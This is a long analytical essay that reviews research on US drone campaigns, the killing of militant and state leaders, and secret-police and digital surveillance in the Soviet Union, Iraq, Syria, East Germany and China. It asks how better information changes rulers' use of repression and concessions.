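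## Drone campaigns and targeted killing: what the studies found

The American drone campaign in Pakistan comes close to testing this. Starting in 2004, the CIA used armed drones to watch and kill militants in the Federally Administered Tribal Areas, a mountainous region of about three million people on the Afghan border. The Pakistani state had little presence there, and the United States had no ground troops. The CIA carried out more than 400 strikes. Its main targets were al-Qaida; the Haqqani network, which fought in Afghanistan; and the Pakistani Taliban, an alliance formed in 2007 to overthrow Pakistan's government.

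Strikes like these could reduce attacks by killing the people who would have carried them out. They could also frighten survivors into changing their behavior, or get an armed group to accept a political demand. Most of the statistical studies count attacks, but a fall in attacks is not evidence of compliance, because a group can hide and stop attacking for a while without conceding anything.

### Fewer attacks in the week of a strike

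Johnston and Sarbahi (2016), in *The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan*, compared weeks with and without strikes in each of the seven districts of Pakistan's tribal areas between January 2007 and September 2011. Because the United States struck more where and when violence was rising, Johnston and Sarbahi controlled for lasting differences between districts and for anything that affected all districts in the same week. They argue that, with these controls, the exact week of a strike was largely a matter of luck. Clouds could hide the target, and Osama bin Laden advised his followers not to leave their safe houses on clear days. The drone might also carry no missiles, or the officials who had to approve the strike might be off duty.

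The average district suffered 0.88 militant attacks a week, but only 0.68 in weeks with a drone strike. The researchers estimate that one more strike in a week would also reduce the number of people killed or injured in attacks from 2.77 to 1.73, though they think this probably overstates the effect. The violence does not seem to have moved to neighbouring areas, since attacks also fell slightly within 25 kilometres of the districts that drones had struck and did not clearly rise anywhere within 150 kilometres.

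Johnston and Sarbahi found no reliable effect after the week of the strike. Militants who lie low for a few days would produce this pattern, so the result is weak evidence that the groups were losing their ability to fight. The study also had no data on recruitment.

Kalyvas expected selective violence to depend on control of territory, but drones let the United States gather information and strike in places it did not control. The strikes reportedly still relied on large networks of informers, and militants killed people they suspected of informing.

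### Fear of the next strike

Asfandyar Mir and Dylan Moore studied a longer period in *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence* (2019), comparing areas American drones could fly over with areas they could not. Violence fell substantially under the drone programme, by more than the damage from the strikes could explain. Mir and Moore attribute much of the fall to militants' efforts to avoid being hit.

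Mir's *The U.S. drone war in Pakistan revisited* describes how the campaign affected al-Qaida and the Pakistani Taliban, based partly on interviews with surviving mid-level members of both groups. Fear of drones crippled routine movement and communication. Leaders and fighters suspected each other of spying for the Americans, and some fighters deserted. The groups struggled to use new recruits because any of them might be a spy.

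This is the finding that matters most for a ruler who wants to control many people with little force. A strike kills a few people, but all those who think they might be next have to change how they live. Desertion is also the closest thing to compliance in these studies, since deserters have stopped doing what the United States wanted them to stop.

In *What Explains Counterterrorism Effectiveness* (2018), Mir argues that campaigns that produce this fear depend on knowing in detail the civilians among whom militants hide, and on acting on leads before they go stale. After 2008 the United States could do both in Pakistan because it had a large fleet of drones, intercepted communications and covert help from Pakistani intelligence. In Yemen, until 2013, it did not keep the targeted regions under constant surveillance, and the Yemeni state could offer little help.

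Pakistan's army also fought the militants during these years, and Mir credits its ground operations with consolidating the gains. They lasted until at least 2014. Fear seems to have suppressed the Pakistani Taliban without ending it, since it later regrouped, especially after the Afghan Taliban took Kabul in 2021, and attacks in Pakistan rose again.

### Leaders hit and leaders missed

Drones often missed the leaders they targeted, so Rigterink (2020), in *The Wane of Command*, could compare groups whose leader had just been killed with groups whose leader had just escaped. The study covers 45 strikes between 2004 and 2015 on people whom an independent Stanford database recognised as leaders. Fifteen strikes killed the leader and thirty did not. Many misses were due to chance, such as a leader leaving a building before the missile arrived. Hits and misses were alike in most measurable ways,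 but hits became more common over time, so Rigterink controlled for that.

Groups that lost a leader later carried out more attacks than groups whose leader escaped. They carried out 48 percent more in the second month after the strike, 70 percent more in the third and 53 percent more in the sixth, with no clear difference in the other months.

Rigterink argues that leaders often restrain their followers because they know that killing civilians costs the group support. A new leader who fears drones can't easily give orders or punish disobedience without revealing where he is. In line with this, attacks on civilians increased, as did attacks that no group claimed, and groups were more likely to split or fight among themselves. But claimed attacks and attacks on military targets also increased, which suggests that some groups wanted revenge or to look strong.

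The main result depends on counting attacks by al-Qaida's branches in other countries. Most of the additional attacks took place outside Pakistan and Afghanistan, and the effect disappears if the count includes only the core organisation and the branch in South Asia. Rigterink has a reasonable case for including the other branches, since al-Qaida's leaders in Pakistan tried to control them. But the core organisation carried out only 30 attacks in those twelve years, compared with 907 by the branch in the Arabian Peninsula, which was growing as Yemen slid into civil war. With only fifteen deaths to study, the paper offers weak evidence that killing a man in Waziristan causes attacks in Yemen.

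### Windy days and calm days

Mahmood and Jetter (2019), in *Military Intervention via Drone Strikes*, doubted that earlier studies had separated the effect of drone strikes from coincidence. Militants who are regrouping move around more, which makes them easier to hit, and they also carry out fewer attacks. A drop in attacks after a strike could therefore have happened without it.

The researchers used wind to isolate the effect of drone strikes on violence. Drones are sensitive to strong gusts, and the CIA launched fewer of its 420 strikes between 2006 and 2016 on windy days. Gusts were not linked to terrorist attacks or Pakistani army operations on the same day, so if violence after windy days differs from violence after calm days, drones are a likely reason.

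Mahmood and Jetter used changes in wind, which affects whether drones can fly, to isolate the effect of drone strikes in Pakistan. They found that strikes increased terrorist attacks over the following days and weeks, although a simple comparison of strikes and later attacks showed no relationship. They attribute 16 percent of all attacks in the period and 2,964 deaths to the strikes. Strikes also led to angrier newspaper coverage of the United States, more anti-American protests, and more Google searches for terms such as "jihad" and "Taliban video". Mahmood and Jetter conclude that the strikes radicalised people outside militant groups.

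The direction of this result is more believable than its size. The main estimate is that each strike caused more than four additional attacks a day in the following week. That would be at least 28 attacks per strike and nearly 12,000 for the whole campaign. The Global Terrorism Database, a standard source, records about that many for all of Pakistan in those years, so the estimate implies far more than 16 percent of that total. Wind may also delay a strike by a day rather than prevent it, which makes it harder to tell which attacks followed from which strike.

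The evidence on radicalisation is indirect, since people may search for "Taliban video" because they have just read the news. Aqil Shah interviewed people in Pakistan and found that drone strikes had no significant effect on militant recruitment. Butt (2019) reviewed Shah's article favourably, and Mir reached a similar conclusion.

### Why the studies disagree

The four studies made different comparisons and counted different attacks.

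| Comparison | Attacks counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks with and without a strike | In the tribal areas, in the same week | Nearly a quarter fewer |
| Areas with and without drones overhead | In the tribal areas, over several years | Substantially fewer |
| Leader killed or missed | By the same group worldwide, over six months | 48 to 70 percent more in three of the months |
| Calm days and windy days | In all of Pakistan, over days and weeks | More |

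Some of these results could be true together. Groups whose leaders escaped also lived under drones, so Rigterink's comparison doesn't measure the effect of the general fear that Mir describes. A drone programme might reduce violence through fear even if each leader's death increased it. Militants might also attack less where drones fly and more in distant cities such as Karachi and Lahore. Johnston and Sarbahi would have missed those attacks because they looked no further than 150 kilometres away, whereas Mahmood and Jetter counted them.

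There is better evidence that drones suppressed militants in the places under drone surveillance than that drones increased violence elsewhere. The second claim depends on one fragile count and one implausibly large estimate. But suppressing militants in one region is a modest achievement for a country that wanted to defeat them.

### What happens to groups that lose their leaders

Governments killed and captured rebel leaders long before they had drones. In *When Heads Roll* (2009), Jenna Jordan studied 298 cases in which terrorist organisations lost leaders. She argued that this rarely made an organisation collapse, and that it could be counterproductive against religious groups, especially large and old ones. Johnston and Sarbahi object that she studied only cases in which a leader was removed, so one can't tell whether these groups would have done better with their leaders in place.

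In *Targeting Top Terrorists* (2012), Bryan Price followed 207 terrorist groups and found that groups that lost a leader tended to end sooner. The effect weakened as groups aged. In *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012), Patrick Johnston, who also studied the drone strikes, compared successful and failed attempts to remove insurgent leaders. Successful attempts made the war more likely to end soon and the government more likely to win.

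The age of a group explains part of the disagreement. A young group may depend on one man's reputation and contacts, while an older one usually has deputies, a budget and rules about who takes over. Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement and political party, and al-Qaida are therefore harder to destroy by killing their leaders than a new group would be.

Research on Israel's killings of Palestinian militants is also divided. Rigterink's review lists a study by Jaeger and Paserman among those that found fewer or less intense attacks, and studies by Hafez and Hatfield and by Kaplan and colleagues among those that found no effect or a harmful one. Israel was also arresting thousands of people and building a barrier around the West Bank in the same period, so the effect of the killings is difficult to isolate.

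The Palestinian case also shows that violence can fall without political compliance. In 2004 Israel killed Ahmed Yassin, the founder of the Islamist movement Hamas, and his successor less than a month later. Suicide bombings declined over the next few years. But Hamas won the Palestinian election of January 2006 and still refused to recognise Israel.

### Killing someone who could have agreed

To make peace, an armed group needs somebody who can accept terms and make its members keep to them. Pakistan's government has often made peace deals with militants, and one group of researchers has documented 24 of them. The leader of the Pakistani Taliban, Hakimullah Mehsud, was reportedly ready for talks when a drone strike killed him in November 2013. According to Rigterink, the group then splintered over whether to negotiate, and its attacks increased sharply. Farooq and colleagues (2020) concluded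 in *Predators and peace* that drone strikes produced some, but not all, of the causes of the failure of Pakistan's settlement.

In 2016 the United States killed the Afghan Taliban's leader, Akhtar Mansour, whom it described as an obstacle to peace. His successor kept fighting. In 2020 the Taliban signed an agreement under which American troops would leave, and in 2021 it took over Afghanistan.

Israel's war with Hezbollah comes closer to successful coercion. Hassan Nasrallah became Hezbollah's leader in 1992 because Israel killed his predecessor, and he made the movement far stronger over the next 32 years. In September 2024 Israel set off explosives hidden in thousands of the group's pagers and radios. Then it killed Nasrallah and, within a week, his expected successor. Hezbollah had said for almost a year that it would keep firing at Israel until the war in Gaza stopped. In November it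 accepted a ceasefire without that condition and agreed to withdraw its fighters from southern Lebanon.

This was a major concession, but killing leaders was only part of what produced it. Israel had also invaded southern Lebanon and bombed much of the country, and roughly 4,000 people in Lebanon had died. Hezbollah's new leader, Naim Qassem, still refused to surrender the group's remaining weapons and pointed out that Israel was continuing its strikes despite the ceasefire. One of these killed Hezbollah's military chief in November 2025. If Israel was going to strike anyway, Hezbollah had less reason to disarm. It started firing at Israel again in March 2026, after Israel and the United States had killed Iran's supreme leader.

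Iran itself conceded less. On 13 June 2025 Israel killed the chief of staff of Iran's armed forces, the commander of its Revolutionary Guards and several nuclear scientists. Iran quickly named replacements and fired hundreds of missiles at Israel before a ceasefire ended the war after twelve days. It then suspended cooperation with United Nations nuclear inspectors and refused to give up enriching uranium. Israel had attacked two days before a planned round of talks between Iran and the United States, so Iran had little reason to think that negotiating would keep its leaders safe.

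On 28 February 2026, American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran did not immediately surrender. It continued to fire missiles and drones, and within about ten days senior clerics had chosen Khamenei's son Mojtaba to succeed him. States can withstand the loss of a leader better than most armed groups, because their armies and ministries can keep working until a new leader takes over.

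### Strikes on unnamed people

From 2008 the United States also struck people in Pakistan whose names it did not know. In these "signature strikes", operators picked targets who behaved like militants. Mahmood and Jetter explain that this put men of military age at risk if they merely looked like members of an armed group.

Choosing targets by their behaviour can produce a list with more innocent people than militants. Suppose that 1,000 of the 100,000 men in a district are militants, and that a pattern of behaviour picks out 90 percent of the militants and 1 percent of the other men. The list would contain 900 militants and 990 other men.

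Even so, any one man would have a strong reason not to join the militants, since staying out would reduce his chance of being on the list from 90 percent to 1 percent. A ruler can therefore make many deadly mistakes and still give people a reason to obey. But this only works if people know what to avoid. If a man can't tell whether carrying a rifle, travelling in a convoy or going to a meeting will put him on the list, he can't make himself safe by obeying.

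In March 2011, a drone fired two missiles at tribal elders who had met in Datta Khel, North Waziristan, to settle a dispute over a chromite mine. The strike killed more than 40 tribesmen and local policemen, according to War on the Rocks. *Living Under Drones* (2012), a report by law clinics at Stanford and New York University, says the elders had told the local military post about the meeting in advance.

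The strike led to disagreements within the Obama administration over how it chose targets. *Double Standards* (2021) describes a policy President Obama announced in 2013 that required near certainty that a strike would cause no civilian casualties. This rule could have served as an assurance to villagers if they had known about it and believed it. But the strikes were covert, and villagers had no court or official to turn to if the CIA broke the rule.

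By the end of 2014, drones had reportedly killed up to 3,096 people in Pakistan, of whom Farooq and colleagues counted up to 960 as civilians. All such figures are doubtful. Rigterink notes that American officials tended to assume that dead men of military age were militants, that militants often sealed off the site of a strike, and that Pakistani media commonly published high counts without evidence.

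These deaths may not have hurt the campaign against the militants. Mir found that drones weakened al-Qaida and the Pakistani Taliban even though they harmed civilians, and Rigterink found no sign that strikes that killed civilians led to more attacks. If these findings are right, a government that only wants to suppress an armed group has little strategic reason to avoid killing civilians by mistake, and the case for avoiding it is moral. A ruler who also wants the surrounding population to stay and work has a stronger strategic reason to avoid it.

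### When bystanders leave

In *Estimating the Impact of Drone Strikes on Civilians Using Call Detail Records* (2025), Bertolotti, Milliff and colleagues measured how bystanders in Yemen reacted to American drones. They followed people who had been within 15 miles of any of 74 strikes between 2010 and 2012, using records of more than 12 billion calls and texts that show roughly where each phone was.

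On the day of a strike, phone users in the area travelled 24 percent further than usual. About 5 percent of them, or 4,500 people, left the area and stayed away for at least a day. Half of those who left were home within five days, but about a quarter were still away after a month. Almost all of those who left were probably civilians, since the strikes targeted only about 390 militants. More people left after strikes that killed civilians, but many also left when no civilian died.

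The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Hidden Costs of Precision*, a summary by the same researchers, reports that people near five other violent events in Yemen, including bombings and a factory explosion, were only about a third as likely to leave as people near drone strikes. The researchers suggest that more people leave after drone strikes because they fear an unseen weapon that can return without warning. Phone records can't confirm this because they show where people went but not why. The comparison also includes only five other events, which is a small sample.

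The United States benefited from militants' fear of drone strikes in Pakistan but not from bystanders' fear of them in Yemen. The bystanders moved away even though the strikes were not aimed at them, which suggests they did not trust American precision to keep them safe. A ruler whose subjects reacted this way could lose workers and taxpayers even if every strike hit its intended target.

### Would this work for a ruler at home?

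A government that controls its territory and keeps records on everyone already meets Mir's two conditions for an effective campaign. It knows who lives where, can demand data from phone companies, and can send police within minutes. Fear and mistrust seem the most likely of the effects found in Pakistan to carry over to such a government's territory. The organisers of a strike or protest need to talk, meet and recruit strangers, which becomes very hard if any new member might be an informer and any call might lead to an arrest. They may be even more exposed than militants, who expect to live in hiding.

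The results on the number of attacks apply less well to domestic rule. Bombings in Waziristan provide little evidence about whether people in a city will pay taxes, work hard or stay away from a demonstration. The backlash that Mahmood and Jetter found may also be weaker when a government acts at home, since they suggest that people resent foreign strikes more than operations by their own government.

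Armed drones would add little for such a ruler. They were useful in Waziristan because the United States could not send police there. A government with a police station in every district can instead arrest people, question them, adjust the punishment to the offence and release anyone arrested by mistake. A ruler who uses arrests well could therefore offer a much better assurance than the CIA could, although he could also use his police to arrest anyone he likes.

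Arresting a leader also keeps alive someone who can later make a deal. Turkey used armed drones and ground troops against the Kurdistan Workers' Party, or PKK, which had fought the state since 1984, and pushed most of its fighters out of the country. In May 2025 the PKK announced that it would disband, after a call to do so from its founder, Abdullah Öcalan, whom Turkey had held in prison since 1999. Drones had probably made the armed struggle look hopeless, but the group could agree to stop because Turkey had not killed the one man most of its members would follow.

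A ruler who removes every organiser may instead face the problem Rigterink describes. If he jails the leaders of a trade union, workers might still strike, but nobody could call the strikes off. He can avoid this only if his surveillance is good enough to stop people from acting together at all.

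## Secret police archives and digital surveillance

Secret police forces have long tried to stop people from acting together. Several of their archives are now open and show how rulers treated their subjects as they learned more about them. Newer records of arrests and public budgets show how rulers have acted with digital surveillance. The argument's second premise was that rulers who can coerce discriminately will do so instead of using indiscriminate violence or making concessions. Fewer innocent people suffer if precise coercion replaces indiscriminate violence, but if it replaces concessions such as welfare, schools or elections, even people whom the police never touch may lose.

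### Why a ruler may knowingly punish innocent people

*Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen* (Gregory, Schröder and Sonin, 2007) shows that a ruler who only wanted to stay in power might deliberately kill and imprison many people who posed no threat to him. Stalin killed and imprisoned many such people, which some writers have attributed to paranoia.

In their model, a share α of the population are enemies who would join a revolt. The revolt succeeds if enemies make up more than a share θ of the population, so the ruler has to bring their share down to θ. He knows how many enemies there are, but not who they are. The police label each person as an enemy or not, and are right with probability ρ. Among the people they label as enemies, the share of real enemies is

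*h* = ρα / (ρα + (1 − ρ)(1 − α))

The ruler removes people with this label, by killing, imprisoning or exiling them, until enemies make up only θ of those who remain. The share of the population he has to remove is

*m* = (α − θ) / (*h* − θ)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a town of 1,000 people includes 100 enemies and that a revolt succeeds if enemies exceed 5 percent.

| Accuracy of the police (ρ) | People removed | Real enemies | Innocent people |
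|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 53 | 53 | 0 |
| 95% | 80 | 54 | 26 |
| 80% | 194 | 60 | 134 |
| 70% | 321 | 66 | 255 |

With police who are right 80 percent of the time, more than two-thirds of the victims are innocent. The ruler knows this, but has no other way to remove enough enemies. Removing innocent people makes the remaining enemies a larger share of the town, so he has to remove more people. A more secure ruler, who could tolerate enemies making up 8 percent of the town, would remove 88 people instead of 194.

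Judging by these figures, better information appears to protect the innocent. But in Gregory and colleagues' model, the ruler can also hold an election, which means moving his policies closer to what citizens want. He becomes less willing to do this as his police become more accurate, because repression then requires fewer victims and he loses less by it.

The same reasoning applies to smaller concessions. Suppose the ruler could prevent the revolt with a concession that is as bad for him as removing 250 people. If his police are right 70 percent of the time, he would have to remove 321 people, so he makes the concession and removes nobody. If their accuracy improves to 80 percent, he withdraws the concession and removes 194. At 95 percent he removes 80, compared with none at 70 percent. Better information therefore reduces the number of victims only if the ruler would have chosen repression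 without it.

### Stalin's three campaigns

Soviet security records show that special tribunals imposed 715,272 executions and 928,892 camp sentences for political offences in 1930–1932 and 1937–1938, a total equal to about 1.5 percent of the adult population. Gregory and colleagues use the archives to compare three campaigns against ordinary citizens.

In 1930 the main targets were kulaks, the richer peasants, whom officials could recognise by their land, livestock and hired workers. Moscow set a limit of 60,000 executions and camp sentences for the first months. The police carried out about 65,000 and deported almost 100,000 families. When some regions tried to deport more people than planned, Moscow refused, and party leaders complained that local officials were punishing peasants who weren't kulaks.

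The campaign that began in August 1937 had much vaguer targets, such as "socially dangerous elements". Moscow initially set limits of 76,000 executions and 193,000 camp sentences, but by November 1938 the police had executed about 387,000 people and imprisoned about 381,000. Stalin had told citizens to report their suspicions even if only 5 percent of them were correct.

A government can collect a great deal of data on people without learning which of them are dangerous. The Soviet police had far more information in 1937 than in 1930. They received reports from about 500,000 informants, and by the end of the decade 50 million people had internal passports that recorded their class and nationality. Gregory and colleagues think the police nevertheless became less accurate, because they relied on denunciations by people with grudges and on prisoners who named their friends under torture. Some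 officers also picked victims whose apartments they wanted.

The three campaigns fit the model but don't test it well, as Gregory and colleagues acknowledge. All of them took place in one country within about a decade, and nobody knows how many enemies Stalin had. The police also executed or imprisoned 85 percent of the people they arrested in 1937, up from about a third in 1930, which fits the model badly. Gregory and colleagues attribute the rise to poorer information and a larger number of enemies. But in the version of the model that covers arrests, the police arrest people at random and then sort them. If enemies are a minority and the police sort people more accurately than chance, they can't convict more than half of the people they arrest. By 1937 the police had probably almost stopped sorting the people they arrested.

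Stalin also ordered campaigns against Poles, Germans and other minorities, in which the police executed about 247,000 people in 1937 and 1938. Gregory and colleagues rate the information behind these campaigns as extremely good, since passports and work records listed nationality. But the records only helped the police find Poles, not identify which Poles were disloyal. An officer told one Polish prisoner that the police had nothing against him, but that he had to sign a confession because he was a Pole. Kalyvas would call this indiscriminate violence. Even with records of nationality, the police made mistakes. In the Perm region, only 390 of the 4,142 people arrested in the campaign against Germans were German.

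The model's ρ measures how well the police apply the ruler's definition of an enemy. Better information protects people who have done nothing only if the ruler defines enemies by what they do.

### Iraq and Syria: punishing groups for lack of names

The political scientist Lisa Blaydes studied the files of Iraq's ruling Ba'th Party for *State of Repression* (2018). She argues that Saddam Hussein's government often wanted to punish individuals but did not always know which ones. In the Kurdish north it had few reliable informers, so it punished families and whole villages. In places it knew well, such as Saddam's home region around Tikrit, it could be more precise. Collective punishment tied people more closely to their ethnic or religious group, which made later revolts easier to organise.

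Before the Anfal campaign, the Iraqi government had counted the villagers in a census but knew much less about which of them were helping the rebels. Communist Bulgaria's security service knew much more about individuals. Martin Dimitrov and Joseph Sassoon compared the two countries in 2014 and found that the Bulgarian service had replaced mass repression with surveillance and targeted repression.

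Syria is a test of whether online data can replace frightened informers, because the government's access to such data changed from month to month. The political scientist Anita Gohdes compared internet access across Syria with government killings, using software to sort more than 60,000 records of killings into targeted and untargeted ones. According to Hertie School's *The connection between internet accessibility and state violence*, the government's violence was more targeted where it provided internet access and more indiscriminate where it restricted access. Gohdes argues that this is because online messages reveal whom to target, especially in areas the government doesn't fully control.

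This suggests that online data can partly replace informers. But the government decided when to cut off the internet, and it may have done so where it was already planning a large assault. In that case, the planned assault would explain the indiscriminate killing better than a lack of information does. Internet access also made only a limited difference. Gohdes (2014) estimates that targeted killings were a minority whether access was full, sporadic or absent.

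### When knowing people better puts them at risk

A ruler may also use good information to find people who are loyal but capable of becoming a threat. *The Anatomy of the Great Terror* (Zakharov and Sonin 2025) uses biographies of more than 1,800 Soviet officers who held a general's rank or its equivalent in 1936. By the end of 1939, at least 780 of them had been shot. Among officers of the same rank, younger ones were more likely to be victims. The army promoted officers largely on merit, so a young general was probably an able one. In 1941, when the army badly needed good commanders, it promoted younger officers faster.

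Stalin spared many former subordinates of Marshal Tukhachevsky, the best-known victim, though he would probably have targeted them if he had been tracing a real conspiracy. Zakharov and Sonin conclude that he was removing people who might one day lead a coup. Age is only a rough measure of ability, and young generals may have seemed dangerous for other reasons, such as ambition. But if the conclusion is right, the purge gave surviving officers little assurance even though it was aimed at individuals, because they could not make themselves safe by being loyal.

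China's treatment of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in the Xinjiang region, shows that digital surveillance can also serve collective punishment. From 2017 the government detained perhaps a million people there, most of them Uyghurs, while building one of the world's densest surveillance networks. The police's Integrated Joint Operations Platform combined data on residents and flagged some for investigation. Human Rights Watch found that the platform treated lawful behaviour, such as using a lot of electricity or avoiding the front door, as suspicious.

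Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared this platform with five other AI systems used by governments in countries including the United States, the Netherlands and Russia. They found that such systems could enable authoritarian practices in democracies as well as autocracies. For example, governments pooled administrative records for police use and included traits that identify members of vulnerable groups. The study relies on public documents about six systems, so it can describe how this happens but not how often.

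### East Germany: fewer prisoners, more harassment

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 85,000 employees and 142,000 unofficial informers in the 1980s, in a country of about 17 million people. Steinert (2022), in *The Impact of Domestic Surveillance on Political Imprisonment*, used Stasi files to compare counties between 1984 and 1988. In counties where the Stasi had more informers for each person it was checking as a possible dissident, it imprisoned fewer people for political reasons the following year.

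But the Stasi also secretly harassed more people in these counties, using methods it called "decomposition", and some victims killed themselves. Agents spread rumours about dissidents, sent anonymous love letters to damage their marriages and got employers to demote them. They also broke into homes and removed objects to make residents feel they were losing control.

Steinert offers two explanations for the fall in imprisonment. Better information let the Stasi clear people it would otherwise have jailed by mistake. It also let the Stasi infiltrate opposition groups and disrupt them without arrests, which would have drawn attention. The first explanation implies a benefit to people under suspicion, but the second means that the number of prisoners can fall while people are punished in other ways. Secret harassment is also a poor threat, because victims who don't know who is harming them,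 or why, can't make it stop by obeying.

The Stasi sent more informers to places with more dissent, so Steinert controlled for the number of people it had registered as opponents. But the number of informers in each county hardly changed over these years, so the results come mostly from comparing counties, which may have differed in ways the files don't record.

### What the spying cost

Surveillance can also damage the population a ruler wants to use. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) compares neighbouring counties on either side of East German district borders. The central government in Berlin set almost all district policy, but each Stasi district office could choose how heavily to spy. These counties therefore lived under similar policies but often had different numbers of informers. The paper links survey respondents to the county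 where they lived just before the Berlin Wall fell and follows them until 2010.

The average county had 38 active informers for every 10,000 residents. Another 14 per 10,000 reduced people's later income by 84 euros a month and increased the share of time they were unemployed by 1.4 percentage points. It also lowered their trust in strangers slightly, by a tenth of a standard deviation. People from heavily spied-on counties were less likely to start businesses or take part in politics. Lichter and colleagues find that getting less education was a main reason for the economic losses.

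These losses suggest that heavy spying reduces a population's strategic value, because people who distrust each other and leave school earlier tend to produce less. But the measurements come from a market economy, after the East German state had disappeared. Trust and a willingness to start a business probably contributed less to a planned economy, so the government may have lost less than these figures imply. It also gained from distrust, which makes opposition harder to organise.

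Digital surveillance might avoid some of this damage. A camera doesn't require anyone to betray a friend, and people may not notice that the police are reading their messages. If so, rulers would have one weaker reason to limit spying, even as tracking each person becomes cheaper. Other harms would remain. Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data*, argue that censorship and surveillance discourage original research, although the data that governments collect can help their countries' AI companies.

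### China: more arrests and less welfare

The most direct evidence on what rulers give their subjects comes from Chinese counties. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) starts with a ruler whose discontented subjects include a few radicals, who might organise a protest, and many moderates, who might join one. If he can't identify the radicals, he can provide everyone with benefits such as clinics and pensions so that the moderates stay at home. Once he can identify the radicals, it is cheaper to arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

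Xu tested this with the Golden Shield Project, a national police programme. Its first phase equipped local police with population databases, internet monitoring, and ID scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. About 40 prefectures, the level of government above counties, had finished this phase by 2005, and about 280 finished later. The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties, in three waves between 2008 and 2012. Xu compared changes in counties with a finished system to changes in counties without one.

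| Phase | Outcome | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Databases and monitoring | Security spending | 3.6 to 11.6 percent higher |
| Databases and monitoring | Welfare spending | 31 million yuan a year lower per county |
| Databases and monitoring | Agricultural spending | 10 million yuan a year lower per county |
| Databases and monitoring | Education spending | No clear change |
| Street cameras | Political prisoners | 0.08 to 0.10 more a year per county |
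| Street cameras | Hospital beds | 2.4 percent fewer |
| Street cameras | Grain output | 4.7 percent lower |
| Street cameras | Welfare centres, school pupils | No clear change |

The average county took only 0.13 political prisoners a year, so the cameras were associated with a large proportional increase in arrests. Welfare spending grew more slowly in counties with surveillance than elsewhere. In an average-sized county of half a million people, the difference was about 60 yuan per resident a year. Xu argues that local governments weren't just moving money from welfare to the police, because the estimated reductions in other spending were about 60 percent larger than the increase in security spending.

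These findings warrant caution. The spending data end in 2007, two years after the first phase, and the prefectures that finished early had won ministry awards for their work, so they may have been unusual in other ways. The effect on grain output is especially hard to explain. Xu uses it to argue that the cameras had not simply made public services more efficient, since city cameras would do little to help farmers, but they would also do little to reduce harvests. Counties that got cameras may have been turning farmland into cities faster than the rest, which could explain lower grain output without any change in what officials wanted to give people. Xu also cannot rule out that officials used better information to direct benefits to particular people.

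East Germany is a counterexample to the idea that force replaces benefits. The economist Cathrin Mohr found that municipalities that had shown opposition to the government got both more new housing and more military units. In the free elections of 1990, the former ruling party lost less support where more housing had been built and lost more where more soldiers had been stationed. These results may be compatible with Xu's theory, which expects rulers to provide benefits such as housing to whole towns when they can't identify individual opponents. The East German government knew which towns opposed it, but not necessarily which residents.

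Xu found that surveillance led to more political prisoners, whereas Steinert found that it led to fewer. Steinert suggests that the results differ because rulers treat doubtful cases differently. East Germany tried to control everyone and jailed people when it was unsure, so better information spared some of them. A government that wants to save money leaves doubtful cases alone, so better information gives it more people to arrest. In the earlier town example, a ruler who already represses people removes fewer of them as his police improve, but a ruler who had been making concessions may start to remove people.

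Facial recognition also seems to reduce protest. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, combines reports of unrest in China with police contracts for facial recognition. Local police bought more of it after unrest in their area. People protest more in good weather, but this increase was smaller in places that had bought more of the technology. This is better evidence than a drop in protests after a purchase, because protests tend to die down by themselves.

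Their study doesn't measure concessions, but protest in China has often led to them. Ching Kwan Lee and Yonghong Zhang described in 2013 how local officials bargained with protesters and frequently paid them to go home. If cameras keep people from protesting, officials no longer have to make these payments. People might be as productive as before and have the same complaints, but they would have less bargaining power.

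Rulers can also punish people they have identified without arresting them. Xu describes how Hugo Chávez's government in Venezuela obtained the names of several million voters who had petitioned to remove him from office in 2004. The government put the names into a simple computer program and distributed it to officials. After the list came out, the earnings of people on it fell by about 5 percent and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points. People who signed such a petition later would have known that they could lose their jobs for it.

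### Do arrests silence other people?

If an arrest makes others angry enough to protest, a ruler may still have to offer concessions. Jennifer Pan and Alexandra Siegel (2020) examined more than 300 million tweets and Google search data from 2010 to 2017 to see what happened after Saudi Arabia imprisoned well-known critics. According to Karpa and colleagues, the critics became less outspoken after their release, but searches for their names increased and their followers expressed more anger at the government. Other prominent critics were not deterred.

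The Saudi government knew exactly whom it was arresting, so better information alone would not have prevented this reaction. Fame probably contributed, because a celebrity's arrest attracts more news coverage than an unknown organiser's. Posting an angry message is also easier and often safer than organising a strike. The results show that arrests can fail to stop criticism, but not that Saudis became better able to obtain anything from their rulers.

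Xu and Steinert both suggest that governments can avoid such a reaction by making repression less visible. But a hidden punishment, like South Africa's secret poisons, does not warn other people. A ruler might try to solve this problem by publicising a few cases and hiding the rest. He might need few public examples where people already assume the police are watching them, as in East Germany.

Phones and social media help protesters too, because they make it easier to find others who share a complaint. *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (2021) presents a formal model that includes both effects. In the model, technology may strengthen authoritarian control even though it helps the opposition, because the government can act before a protest begins.

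### Who gains and who loses

Whether better information helps innocent people depends on what the ruler would have done without it. Under Stalin or Saddam Hussein, the alternative was often mass violence, and more accurate policing might have spared many thousands of people. Xu points out that stable dictatorships today rarely use large-scale indiscriminate repression, so better information would spare fewer innocent people there. Many of these governments keep people quiet partly by giving them benefits, which better information could allow them to reduce.

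In China, street cameras were associated with about one more political prisoner a year for every ten counties. Ten average counties have about five million residents, and the earlier phase of surveillance was associated with about 60 yuan less welfare spending per resident a year. Going to prison is so much worse than losing 60 yuan that the few additional prisoners may account for a large part of the total harm. The data don't show whether police made fewer mistakes, so surveillance might also have helped some people who would otherwise have been wrongly suspected.

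The evidence that better information reduces concessions comes mainly from this one study, while the effects on arrests and protest are better established. But welfare spending is only one of the things people get from a ruler. People who can't organise may also find it harder to stop a land seizure or recover unpaid wages, and none of these studies measures those losses.

People who are safer today because the ruler has better information could also lose that protection if he changes his mind about who is an enemy. Soviet passports recorded nationality years before Stalin decided that being Polish was grounds for arrest. So even people with no reason to fear a surveillance system now have an interest in whether people could resist its use later.

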